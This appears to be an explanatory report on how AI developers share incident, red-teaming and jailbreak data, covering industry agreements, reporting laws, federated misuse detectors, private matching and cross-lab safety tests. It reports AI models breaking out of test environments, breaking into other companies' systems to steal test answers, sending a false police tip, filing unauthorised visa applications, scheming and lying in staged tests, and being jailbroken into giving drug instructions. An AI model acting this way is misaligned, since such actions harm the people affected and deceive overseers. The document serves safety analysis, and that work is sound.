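| ASIAS | MITRE, without names | Trusted operator and law |
| Swift's trial | Only the bank | Federated learning and other privacy technology |
| Boston pay study | Only the employer | Secure multi-party computation |

Only the Boston study depended on cryptography to protect real records. Cryptography suited the task because the council wanted totals and did not need to see anyone's payroll. Banks have a similar reason to try it because they look for statistical patterns in millions of payments in the same format.

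Somebody usually has to read an account of an accident to learn why it happened. NASA's analysts call pilots, and toxicologists may want to ask a rival about a strange result. Encryption would hinder that work, so these schemes rely on an operator that everyone trusts. For the same reason, AI developers would probably need someone they all trust to read detailed incident reports, even if they used cryptography to count incidents.

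People who report failures may still fear punishment even if they trust whoever reads the reports. In aviation, the regulator that could impose penalties addressed that fear by agreeing to waive some of them. The drug companies did not need such a promise because an old animal study seldom exposes its owner to a penalty.

Removing names also hides the source better in a large group. An account of a bad landing could come from any of 47 airlines, but in a group of six AI developers, readers might recognise the company from the product or from how its model behaved. eTRANSAFE had a similar difficulty with 13 companies, so its plan for partial sharing removed the drug's target and intended use as well as the company's name.

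## What safety information do AI developers share now?

AI developers share some safety information with their rivals, mostly about attacks by outsiders. They do this mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with six members. Technology companies have proposed a broader exchange that would also cover developers' own accidents. New laws require developers to report serious incidents to governments.

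### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum began by sharing material that its members had already published. According to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it alerted researchers at the other companies when Anthropic described several jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and when OpenAI reported on people misusing its models.

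In March 2025 all six companies signed a voluntary agreement to share more, after about a year of work by their experts and lawyers on its scope and legal protections. It covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards or corrupt the model, such as a jailbreak or a way to poison its training data.
- Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or get into it without permission. Members can share who is behind an attempt and how it works.
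- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. For example, a company that receives a rival's jailbreaks may add them to its own tests or use them to generate artificial training examples that close a known gap in its model's safeguards. It may not use them for other commercial purposes, although its rivals would find it hard to check whether it complies.

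In a February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum said its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, questions about subjects such as biology or hacking that may have a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

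The Forum does not disclose how many items its members exchanged, who contributed them or which faults they helped to fix. In May it said the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gave no examples. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the companies share their most serious problems or only the ones that are easy to disclose.

Every other developer is outside the agreement, including xAI, which makes Grok, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. The Forum said in February that it planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this.

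Independent researchers have no common channel for reporting flaws either. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* explains that reporting a flaw to one developer does not speed up a report to another. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models has to report it to each company separately.

The three categories fit attacks better than accidents. When Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, nobody had attacked the model, and filling in a web form is not a particularly dangerous ability. Anthropic could perhaps have shared the case as an example of a model acting autonomously, but the voluntary agreement did not require it to.

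### Sharing, reporting and response

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum separates three activities that people often confuse. Suppose a model breaks out of a test environment and enters another company's computers:

- Incident response is the emergency work. The developer cuts off the model's access, finds out which systems it entered and helps their owners recover.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body, usually by a deadline that the law sets.
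- Information sharing is telling other developers which gap let the model out, so that they can look for the same gap in their own systems.

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers only information sharing. In slides for a government workshop, the Forum says it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". It argues that near misses and other early warnings usually belong in voluntary channels, and that companies will share less with one another if doing so also obliges them to report to a regulator.

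The argument is plausible, since pilots were reluctant at first to report to the FAA. But the Forum's members would themselves have to file the reports, and they benefit from narrow reporting rules. If sharing and reporting are kept strictly apart, six competitors could know about a near miss without any regulator knowing.

### Cooperation against copying

Distillation, the method behind Effiris, is training a model on another model's outputs. It is called "adversarial" when a company uses it to copy a rival's model on a large scale, against the rival's terms of service.

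Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. All three had published complaints about distillation in February.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress that distillation is a safety problem because it can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). If the copier then publishes the new model, criminals can use it without those safeguards.

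The companies also have a commercial reason to cooperate, because a copier can sell similar abilities without paying for the original research. If one developer blocks a group of accounts for suspicious queries, the copier may move to another developer's model. A warning from the first developer could help the second recognise the same pattern. The public reports do not show what details the companies exchange, or whether sharing them has stopped any copying.

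Rivals seem most willing to cooperate when an outsider threatens all of them and the company giving the warning has done nothing wrong. British banks share confirmed fraud cases through Cifas under similar conditions. By contrast, a developer that reports its own model's misbehaviour admits a failure, and its rivals get much of the benefit.

This kind of cooperation could also make it harder to bring in Chinese developers. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) quotes Chinese state media, which took the news as evidence of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress".

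### The SAFE proposal

The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, would collect reports of accidents that do not fit well into the Forum's categories. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, published a draft proposal for SAFE on August 4, 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed one such accident, in which its models had broken into Hugging Face. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Hugging Face among the companies that wrote the draft, along with Cisco, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA and Red Hat.

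According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report any case in which an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, or breaches confidential information. They would also have to report certain near misses, and any system that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

The draft says that a company's belief that the target was part of a test "may explain an incident", but the company would still have to report it. This rule would cover the three break-ins that Anthropic found in its test records in July. It is less clear whether the rule would cover the false police tip, because Claude used a form open to the public.

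Cybersecurity Dive and Axios give the deadlines:

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary account, if security, legal and investigative limits allow |
| 90 days | Report on what it has fixed |

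Members would also have to preserve the evidence, including the prompts, the tools the system used, its permissions and a record of its actions. Justin Boitano, a vice president at NVIDIA, compared this record to an aircraft's flight recorder. SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur at different companies and recommend ways to prevent them. The Linux Foundation says SAFE might also publish tests and detection rules that other companies could run.

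No deadline helps if a company does not know that anything happened, and Anthropic took until July to discover a break-in from April.

The drafters modelled SAFE on NASA's aviation reporting scheme, but SAFE would not shield members from penalties as that scheme shields pilots. Axios notes that SAFE has no formal safe harbour, which would legally protect a company that discloses something damaging. The alliance is relying on the existing habit of sharing among cybersecurity companies. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios there had been "very little pushback". But NVIDIA helped write the draft, and the developers with the most to disclose had not joined.

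OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the Open Secure AI Alliance in August, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Amazon had joined by then, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*, and Microsoft was contributing software for testing AI systems. In September the alliance became a project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. The alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed the SAFE guidelines that month as a draft open for comment.

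### Plans for a government-backed centre

Many American industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan made Homeland Security, the White House's cyber office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly responsible for it.

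In February 2026 Nick Andersen, an official at the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, said that the White House's proposal for an AI information-sharing centre was "a pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that officials were still weighing several options and did not want to duplicate what companies already had. A private organisation in Florida has used the name AI-ISAC since October 2025, but it is not the centre the White House proposed.

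Some of the people who would use a new centre doubt that it is needed. The information technology industry's own centre, IT-ISAC, made the case in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using existing bodies. Meserole similarly argued to Congress in June that building on relationships of trust would be faster than starting new institutions.

The US government has moved faster on a narrower task, sharing information about software vulnerabilities. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a clearinghouse for these within 30 days, and Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported its launch in July. AI developers and operators of essential services, such as banks, hospitals and energy networks, use it to share information about flaws that AI systems find in software and to avoid duplicating work.

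Anthropic's Project Glasswing has a similar purpose. It gave more than 40 companies access to an unreleased model so that they could find and fix flaws in critical software, though Madhavi Singh warns that such an exclusive group could break antitrust law. Both arrangements deal with flaws in ordinary software and do not collect cases in which an AI model itself misbehaved.

### Reports that the law requires

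California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law exempts the reports from public records requests. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymized annual summary, which is normally all a competitor would see.

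The law sets a high threshold. It covers deaths and injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls. The false police tip falls far below that threshold. By contrast, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as any event that caused or could have caused real-world harm, and notes that researchers had not agreed on a definition by July 2025.

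New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it will give large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents to the state. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors might find incidents that a company had failed to report.

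In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets more exact deadlines for the first report:

| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
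| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act's general duty still applies to it. The Act also requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, so they have no general duty to show one developer's report to another. Rivals learn from these reports only if an authority identifies the lesson and publishes it.

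The American federal government has made a broader demand, but with less legal detail. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form during testing, none of which was processed. The White House's AI task force then declared that all AI companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. The statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

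The task force discussed national standards for developers' incident reports on November 12, and EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) describes them as still under discussion. It also notes that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is due to expire on December 11, 2026. The Act protects companies from some lawsuits when they share signs of a cyberattack or ways to defend against one. Even if Congress renews it, the Act may not protect a developer that describes how its own model went wrong when no attacker was involved.

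### What rivals can read and what they never see

Forum members can read what their rivals share through it, including jailbreak collections, test data and details of attacks. They rely on a contract, the group's small size and an intermediary to keep this material from spreading, much as the drug companies in eTRANSAFE relied on Lhasa and a common legal agreement.

None of the public descriptions of the Forum, SAFE or the government channels mentions federated learning, secure aggregation or any other way to compute on data without revealing it. The Forum refers to its "legal and technical infrastructure" without explaining it, so it may use methods it has not disclosed.

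CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) invites companies to report AI security incidents through a web form that uses "an encrypted channel". The encryption stops outsiders from reading a report on its way to CISA, but CISA can read all of it. MELLODDY's masks hid each company's update even from the server that received it.

No known channel carries developers' full internal records, such as complete test transcripts or files on near misses. When Anthropic looked for further break-ins, it could search only its own transcripts. SAFE would require members to preserve such records after an incident, but not to hand them over. Companies could exchange results on dangerous abilities under the Forum's agreement, but the Forum's public reports do not show whether anyone has shared results for an unreleased model. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a joint exercise in 2025.

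Each developer can count how often its own models have tried to leave a test environment or worked around a restriction, but nobody publishes a combined figure for the six companies. A developer that finds three such cases in a year cannot tell how safe its models are compared with the others'.

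## Could AI developers pool incident and red-teaming data without revealing it?

AI developers could pool some of their safety records using existing methods. They could jointly train a detector for dangerous prompts, identify abusive accounts they have in common, or add up their incidents without disclosing any developer's count. Each method suits a different kind of record, but none can show why a particular incident happened.

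### Training a joint misuse detector

A misuse detector is a model that reads users' prompts and flags attempts to get something harmful. Every developer has red-teaming prompts to train one on, but each collection is limited to what its own testers thought of and its own users tried. MELLODDY's common trunk and private heads would suit this task:

1. The developers choose a public language model that turns any text into a list of numbers of fixed length, called an embedding.
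2. Each developer converts its red-teaming prompts and a sample of harmless prompts, and labels them according to its own policy.
3. The developers train the trunk and heads as the drug companies did, with a neutral operator adding up the masked trunk updates.
4. After training, each developer has its own complete detector and decides how suspicious a prompt must be before the detector blocks it.

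Developers need private heads because they have different rules. One may help a security researcher write code that exploits a known flaw, while another refuses. A single joint model would have to learn both answers to the same prompt. With private heads, the trunk only has to recognise a request for exploit code, and each head applies its owner's rule. *Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training* (2026) tested a similar arrangement on six simulated robots that were identical except that the same command moved each one differently. Averaging everything into one model worked badly, and private heads helped most in this test.

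Each developer has to keep its embeddings in-house along with its prompts. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that an attacker can turn an embedding back into nearly the original text. The trunk can also leak information about its training prompts, as the drug companies' trunk did about molecules.

### What the experiments found

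Researchers have published several experiments with federated detectors since 2025. All of those described here simulated the participants, and none used an AI developer's private records.

The smallest study, *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning* (Jayathilaka, 2025), divided 509 prompts, some of which tried to override a model's instructions, among three participants. The federated detector and one trained on the pooled data both classified all 102 test prompts correctly, which Jayathilaka attributes to the small, controlled data set. The test was too easy to show whether federated training reduces accuracy.

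Mozilla.ai's *Federate Phishing Detection* used far more data, with ten participants holding about 83,000 web links each. The federated detector made three times as many errors as the one trained on pooled data. However, the pooled model trained for longer, so federated training may not explain the whole difference.

Zia, Castro and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse*, came closer to real conditions. They collected 219,577 public posts from 50 independently run servers of the social network Mastodon and trained detectors for harmful posts. However, the labels came from an automatic tool rather than the servers' moderators.

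Yu and colleagues studied AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using tools and messaging one another. Their detector uses these messages to flag groups of agents that are behaving unsafely. The researchers divided 2,000 recorded tasks from a public benchmark among four operators.

The table compares the four experiments. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is perfect. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen unsafe case a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

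| What the detector looks for | Measure | One participant's data | Federated | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that override instructions | Accuracy | – | 100% | 100% |
| Phishing links | Accuracy | – | 95.2% | 98.4% |
| Harmful posts | F1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | – |
| Unsafe AI agents | AUROC | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Federated training seldom beats pooling the same data, and the pooled model had a slightly different design, so the result in the last row is probably partly due to other improvements in the detector. Another of Yu and colleagues' tests offers a fairer comparison. Each operator's agents did a different kind of task, and the joint detector scored within 0.03 of the pooled one on every kind. Detectors trained on a single other operator's tasks averaged only 0.54 to 0.57.

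That is a good reason for developers to train together, because a detector may miss kinds of abuse that its owner has never seen. Joint training also helped in a live test. Attackers who hid instructions in the agents' data succeeded 40% of the time with no detector, 32% on average with detectors trained by single operators, and 23% with the federated detector.

Federated training did much worse when the operators had very uneven data. In one test, where half of the operators had no unsafe examples, ordinary federated averaging scored 0.52, and a version that limits how far each operator's model can drift from the joint one scored 0.58. Training on pooled data still reached about 0.70. Developers could face this problem with rare kinds of misuse, such as serious attempts to make a biological weapon, which perhaps only one or two of them have recorded.

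Computation should be a minor obstacle. Yu and colleagues' detector has about half a million weights, while a single layer of a large MELLODDY model has tens of millions. The detector checks a case in about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

### Why a detector is safer than a joint chatbot

Developers could also use their private data to train a joint model that answers users, but this is riskier. In *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI*, Noh and Baek (2025) fine-tuned a chatbot with 20 simulated participants. Harmful answers made up 30% of the training data. The share of dangerous requests the chatbot handled safely fell from 99.6% to 72.5%, and its helpfulness score fell from 6.8 to 2.7 out of 10.

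Safety rose to 96.3% and helpfulness to 6.1 when each participant filtered its data before training and the server then trained the joint model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. *FedDetox* (2026) warns that even when no participant is malicious, ordinary private text, such as emotional emails, can undo a model's earlier safety training. A misuse detector largely avoids this problem because it learns to label harmful text rather than write it.

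Noh and Baek's filter also shows why a detector needs examples of the abuse it will face. The standard version caught 0.5% of the harmful answers in their data. After training on similar examples, it caught 73.7%, although only 57% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

If all the developers use a joint detector with the same trunk, a prompt that gets past one developer's version is more likely to get past the others. Someone who stole a copy could also test prompts on it in private until one got through. Developers would be wise to keep running their own detectors alongside the joint one.

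### Matching abusive accounts

A person banned by one developer can open an account with another. Developers might therefore want to find matches between their lists of email addresses, phone numbers or internet addresses linked to abuse, without revealing the other entries.

Replacing each entry with its hash does not hide it well enough. Staff at the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, explain that anyone can hash every possible phone number and look for matches. They say a computer can recover a hashed Social Security number this way in seconds.

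Private set intersection prevents this by adding secrets that neither side knows in full. In one common version, developers A and B do the following:

1. Each turns its entries into numbers with the same hash function.
2. A raises its numbers to a secret power, a, and sends them to B, which raises them to its own secret power, b.
3. B's list goes through the same process in the opposite order.
4. The developers compare the results. An entry on both lists has become the same number, because (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ.

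Suppose an entry's hash is 2, A's secret is 3 and B's is 5. For the copy on A's list, A calculates 2³ = 8, then B calculates 8⁵ = 32,768. For the copy on B's list, B calculates 2⁵ = 32, then A calculates 32³, which is also 32,768. Real systems use enormous numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so nobody can work backwards to the secrets.

*Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) presents a version for larger groups and tests it on real records. Canadian universities and research institutions look for outside internet addresses that contact at least three of them within an hour, which is a good sign of an attack. They currently send readable logs to a central organisation. In the new protocol, each institution turns every address into a fragment of a secret. Any three fragments of the same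 address from different institutions combine to give zero, so the server can detect a match without seeing the address, while fewer than three reveal nothing.

The researchers used a week of logs from 54 institutions. In an average hour, 33 of them had data to compare, the longest list had about 144,000 addresses, and the server took 170 seconds. Much of that work is checking every possible group of three institutions. There are 5,456 such groups among 33 institutions, but there would be only 20 among six AI developers.

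This evidence is stronger than the evidence for joint detectors, and the task is similar. Three American developers already share information about attempts to copy their models, and they could use matching to find accounts that are querying several models at once. A match would only be a reason to investigate, since thousands of innocent people may share a university's internet address. A careful attacker can avoid a match by using a different email address for each developer.

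### Why guessing still works

Private set intersection hides the entries that do not match, but it does not verify that a member really had an entry before the comparison. A developer could add a rival's suspected customer to its own list and learn whether the rival had flagged that customer for abuse. Arpaci and colleagues note that even protocols designed to stop dishonest participants are vulnerable to such false entries.

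Short entries are the easiest to guess. In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025), researchers tested 7,000 phone numbers a second against the messaging service without being blocked, and confirmed 3.5 billion accounts. At that speed, someone could test all of the roughly 500 million US phone numbers in about 20 hours. Unlimited guesses would defeat a private matching protocol in the same way, although WhatsApp's lookup was not one.

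A neutral operator could limit how many entries each developer submits and how often. Requiring a match among three developers would also help, because a developer submitting guesses could confirm one only if two others had the same entry. This rule gives less protection if two developers collude, and it misses accounts that have abused only two services.

### Why matching suits prompts less well

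The protocol reveals only the jailbreaks that both developers already know, so neither learns a new one. A developer most needs the prompts that its rivals have and it lacks, and the protocol keeps those secret. Members of the Frontier Model Forum avoid this problem by giving one another collections of jailbreaks.

A developer could instead check its users' prompts against a rival's secret list, but exact matching would miss most variations. "Pretend you are my grandmother, a retired chemist" and "Act as my grandma, who used to be a chemist" are the same request but have completely different hashes. Converting prompts to lowercase and removing punctuation before hashing would catch only trivial changes.

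MELLODDY used a hash that usually gave similar molecules the same value, and developers could try the same with embeddings of prompts. Putting more prompts under each value would catch more paraphrases, but it would also match more harmless prompts and make the groups easier to guess. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), a review of jailbreak defences, found that a trained detector is usually better at recognising new variations. However, training one takes much more data.

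### Adding up incidents in secret

A joint total would let each developer compare its own failures with those of the whole group. This is the easiest of the three designs to build because the calculation needs only addition. Each developer would count its test runs and failures in agreed categories. As in the Boston pay study, it would then send masked counts to one organisation and the masks to another. Subtracting the total of the masks from the total of the masked counts would give the true total.

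Suppose five developers each run 1,000 tests to see whether a model tries to leave its test environment, and no model does. The masks for the five failure counts are 412, 77, 903, 256 and 640. Since every true count is zero, the first organisation receives these same numbers. It can't tell whether the developer that sent 412 had no failures or twelve. Both organisations get a total of 2,288, so the group had no failures in 5,000 runs.

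Having no failures in a test does not prove that the models never fail. If p is the chance of failure in one run and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, set this to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3/n

With 1,000 test runs and no failures, a developer can be 95% confident that its model's failure rate is below about 0.3%. With 5,000, the limit falls to about 0.06%. The tests must also resemble the model's real use. Developers would learn much less from repeating the same 50 tasks 100 times than from running 5,000 different tasks.

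The lower limit applies to each model only if all five fail at the same rate, which they may not, since their developers trained them differently. Suppose four models never fail and the fifth fails in 0.25% of runs. The fifth still has an 8% chance of getting through 1,000 runs without a failure, in which case the group would report a limit of 0.06%. That limit would be true of the five models' average rate, which is 0.05%, but the fifth model's failure rate would be about four times the limit.

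The total may be more useful when some tests fail. If developer A had three failures in its 1,000 runs and the group had four in 5,000, the other four developers had only one between them. If all the models were equally reliable, the chance of A having at least three of the four failures would be about 3%. A would have good reason to look for a fault of its own, without needing to know which rival had the other failure.

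Detecting very rare incidents would take far more tests. Anthropic found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs in July, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, 5,000 runs would have only a 10% chance of including one or more. The large developers already have enough transcripts to search for such cases on their own, so a joint total would mainly help them compare their incident rates.

### What can go wrong with a secret total

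*SCRAM* (2020) describes a comparable system that researchers at MIT built for data on losses from cyberattacks. MIT News reports that the companies' data stayed locked throughout the calculation, and that every company had to use its own key to help unlock the answer.

One of the companies entered its data in the wrong format, which harmed the analysis, according to *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022). As in the Boston study, secrecy makes such mistakes hard to trace, and deliberate lies are even harder to detect. *Reduce to the Max* (2011), which proposes a similar method for adding up security incidents across many organisations, assumes that no participant enters false data.

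A correct total can also reveal too much. If the group had one serious incident and developer A had none, A knows that it happened at one of its four rivals, and a news report may be enough to identify which one. The operator could withhold any total below, say, five, but the most serious incidents are so rare that their total might never reach that threshold.

### How the records differ from drug data

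The drug companies had unusually suitable data for joint training. AI safety records differ from them in four ways that matter here.

| | Drug companies' data | AI developers' safety records |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Molecules, all described by the same kind of fingerprint | Prompts, long transcripts and written reports |
| Amount | About 100 million main measurements | Many red-teaming prompts but few serious incidents |
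| Result | A laboratory measurement | Often a judgement about what counts as harmful |
| Useful life | Decades | Sometimes only months |

The difference in format is the easiest to handle, at least for prompts, because an embedding represents a prompt roughly as a fingerprint represents a molecule. Long transcripts are harder. Yu and colleagues averaged each agent's messages over the last three rounds of a task. This keeps the general subject but can lose the one command that caused the problem.

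Developers would have more red-teaming data than incident data to pool. Red-teaming can produce as many prompts as a developer is willing to pay for, so a joint detector would have enough to learn from. A model trained to predict serious incidents would have only a handful of examples and would probably memorise them.

Judgements are less reliable than measurements. When Zia and colleagues reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate moderators' mistakes and inconsistency, the detectors' average score fell by about 13%. Yu and colleagues used one AI model to label agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe and another to check the labels. The two models' agreement was only about 0.4, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Drug assays also give conflicting results, but a company can repeat an experiment to see which result was right.

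A compound's effect on a protein is the same today as 20 years ago, but AI developers replace their models within months. When Yu and colleagues repeated their experiment with a different language model running the agents, their detector's score fell from 0.73 to 0.64 on one benchmark and from 0.88 to 0.73 on another. Incident rates are also specific to each model, so a total that combines several generations may describe none of them well.

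Misuse prompts should stay useful for longer, because a request for help with a nerve agent is dangerous whichever model receives it, even if the wording that gets past the safeguards changes. Labelled prompts are therefore the closest match to the drug companies' data among all the safety records that AI developers hold.

### Why written reports still need a reader

The false tip to the Philadelphia police would add one to a secret total, perhaps under "unauthorised action on a live website". The total would omit the lesson for other developers, that Claude's instructions did not prohibit submitting forms. A detector trained on the transcript might learn to flag similar behaviour, but it could not show engineers the gap in the instructions.

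Privacy-preserving methods remove or hide the details of individual records, but those details are what make an incident report useful. The developers would therefore still need a trusted reader, like the NASA staff who read pilots' safety reports. Totals that hide each developer's figures could help that reader choose where to look. If failures in one category rose across the group, a neutral operator could ask the members for reports on that category alone.

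The developers would need clear rules for such requests. Kassem, Banks and colleagues (2025), in *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI*, find that each organisation writes its access rules differently, which makes it harder for them to work together. They propose rules that a computer can check, such as one that releases a data set only after its owners have signed. AI developers could use such rules to let the operator calculate totals automatically but require the owner's approval before anyone reads a transcript.

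### Agreeing on what to count

All of this requires developers to use the same categories, but no set is generally accepted. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) asks when an incident begins and ends, and whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. One developer might count the 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted as one incident and another might count them as 20, so adding their counts would give a meaningless total.

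Existing schemes also classify incidents differently, some by cause and others by the harm done. The false police tip could be a failure of instructions under one scheme and false information given to a public body under another. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that public databases also differ in what they count as an incident. One lists a case about authors' ethics and journals' screening of papers, which does not meet the OECD's definition. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a common format for one sector and argues that the lack of a standard has held back the analysis of incidents.

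The developers would have to settle these questions before they masked any numbers, because nobody could reclassify a rival's cases afterwards. They would also need to agree on a definition of a test run, since a company that counts every attempt separately will seem to have a lower failure rate than one that counts only completed tasks.

Developers with different policies could still train a joint misuse detector if each kept a private head that applied its own policy. To total their incidents, they would have to count them under the same policy, because every developer's count goes into the same sum.

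## Could AI developers test each other's models without exposing weights or tests?

AI developers can already test each other's models if they are willing to reveal the test questions. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025. Keeping both the model weights and the questions secret is harder, because the model and the questions have to be on the same computer when the test runs. If the tester runs the test, it needs the weights and could copy them. If the model's developer runs it, the developer can read the questions.

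A test loses much of its value once the developer has seen it, because a model trained on the questions can score well from memory. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to a student seeing the exam in advance. A model can be trained on test questions by accident, for example if they stay in a server's logs and later end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models they examined.

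Models may also look for the answers. Fortune (2026) reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to steal the answers to a test.

### Testing through an ordinary interface

The simplest method is to send the test questions through an API, the interface that lets customers' software use a model, so the weights stay on the developer's computers. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. They didn't change the models' training, so the models could still refuse.

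OpenAI ran the Claude models through four groups of tests and compared them with its own models. The table gives an example from each group.

| What OpenAI tested | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Users try to extract a password from the model's hidden instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini |
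| Avoiding false statements | Factual questions, with no web search | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors |
| Scheming | 13 staged tasks, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, with almost no difference between the companies overall |

In one of the scheming tasks, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool. It then faces a situation where using the tool would give a much better result. The researchers recorded whether the model broke its promise and whether it lied about that afterwards.

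OpenAI's general-purpose models did less well in Anthropic's tests. heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would help with harmful requests if the user kept trying and gave a flimsy excuse, such as doing research to prevent harm. They gave detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Anthropic found none of the models seriously misaligned, and it rated o3 as better aligned than its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. A company has little reason to invent a finding that favors a rival, which makes the exercise more credible.

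The comparison still favoured Claude, because OpenAI had developed almost all of its scheming tasks by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models. Another test replayed conversations that human testers had designed to defeat particular OpenAI models. Claude may have had different weaknesses that these tests missed. Developers can benefit from a rival's tests for the same reason, since those tests may reveal weaknesses that their own miss. OpenAI said it valued Anthropic's less conventional scenarios, including ones about whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour.

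The exercise had two larger limitations. OpenAI's questions went to Anthropic's servers in readable form, so Anthropic could have kept them. Because the companies tested only public models, the results also came too late to affect a release. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results appeared in August. Testing unreleased models would catch problems earlier, but it is less clear that competition law allows it.

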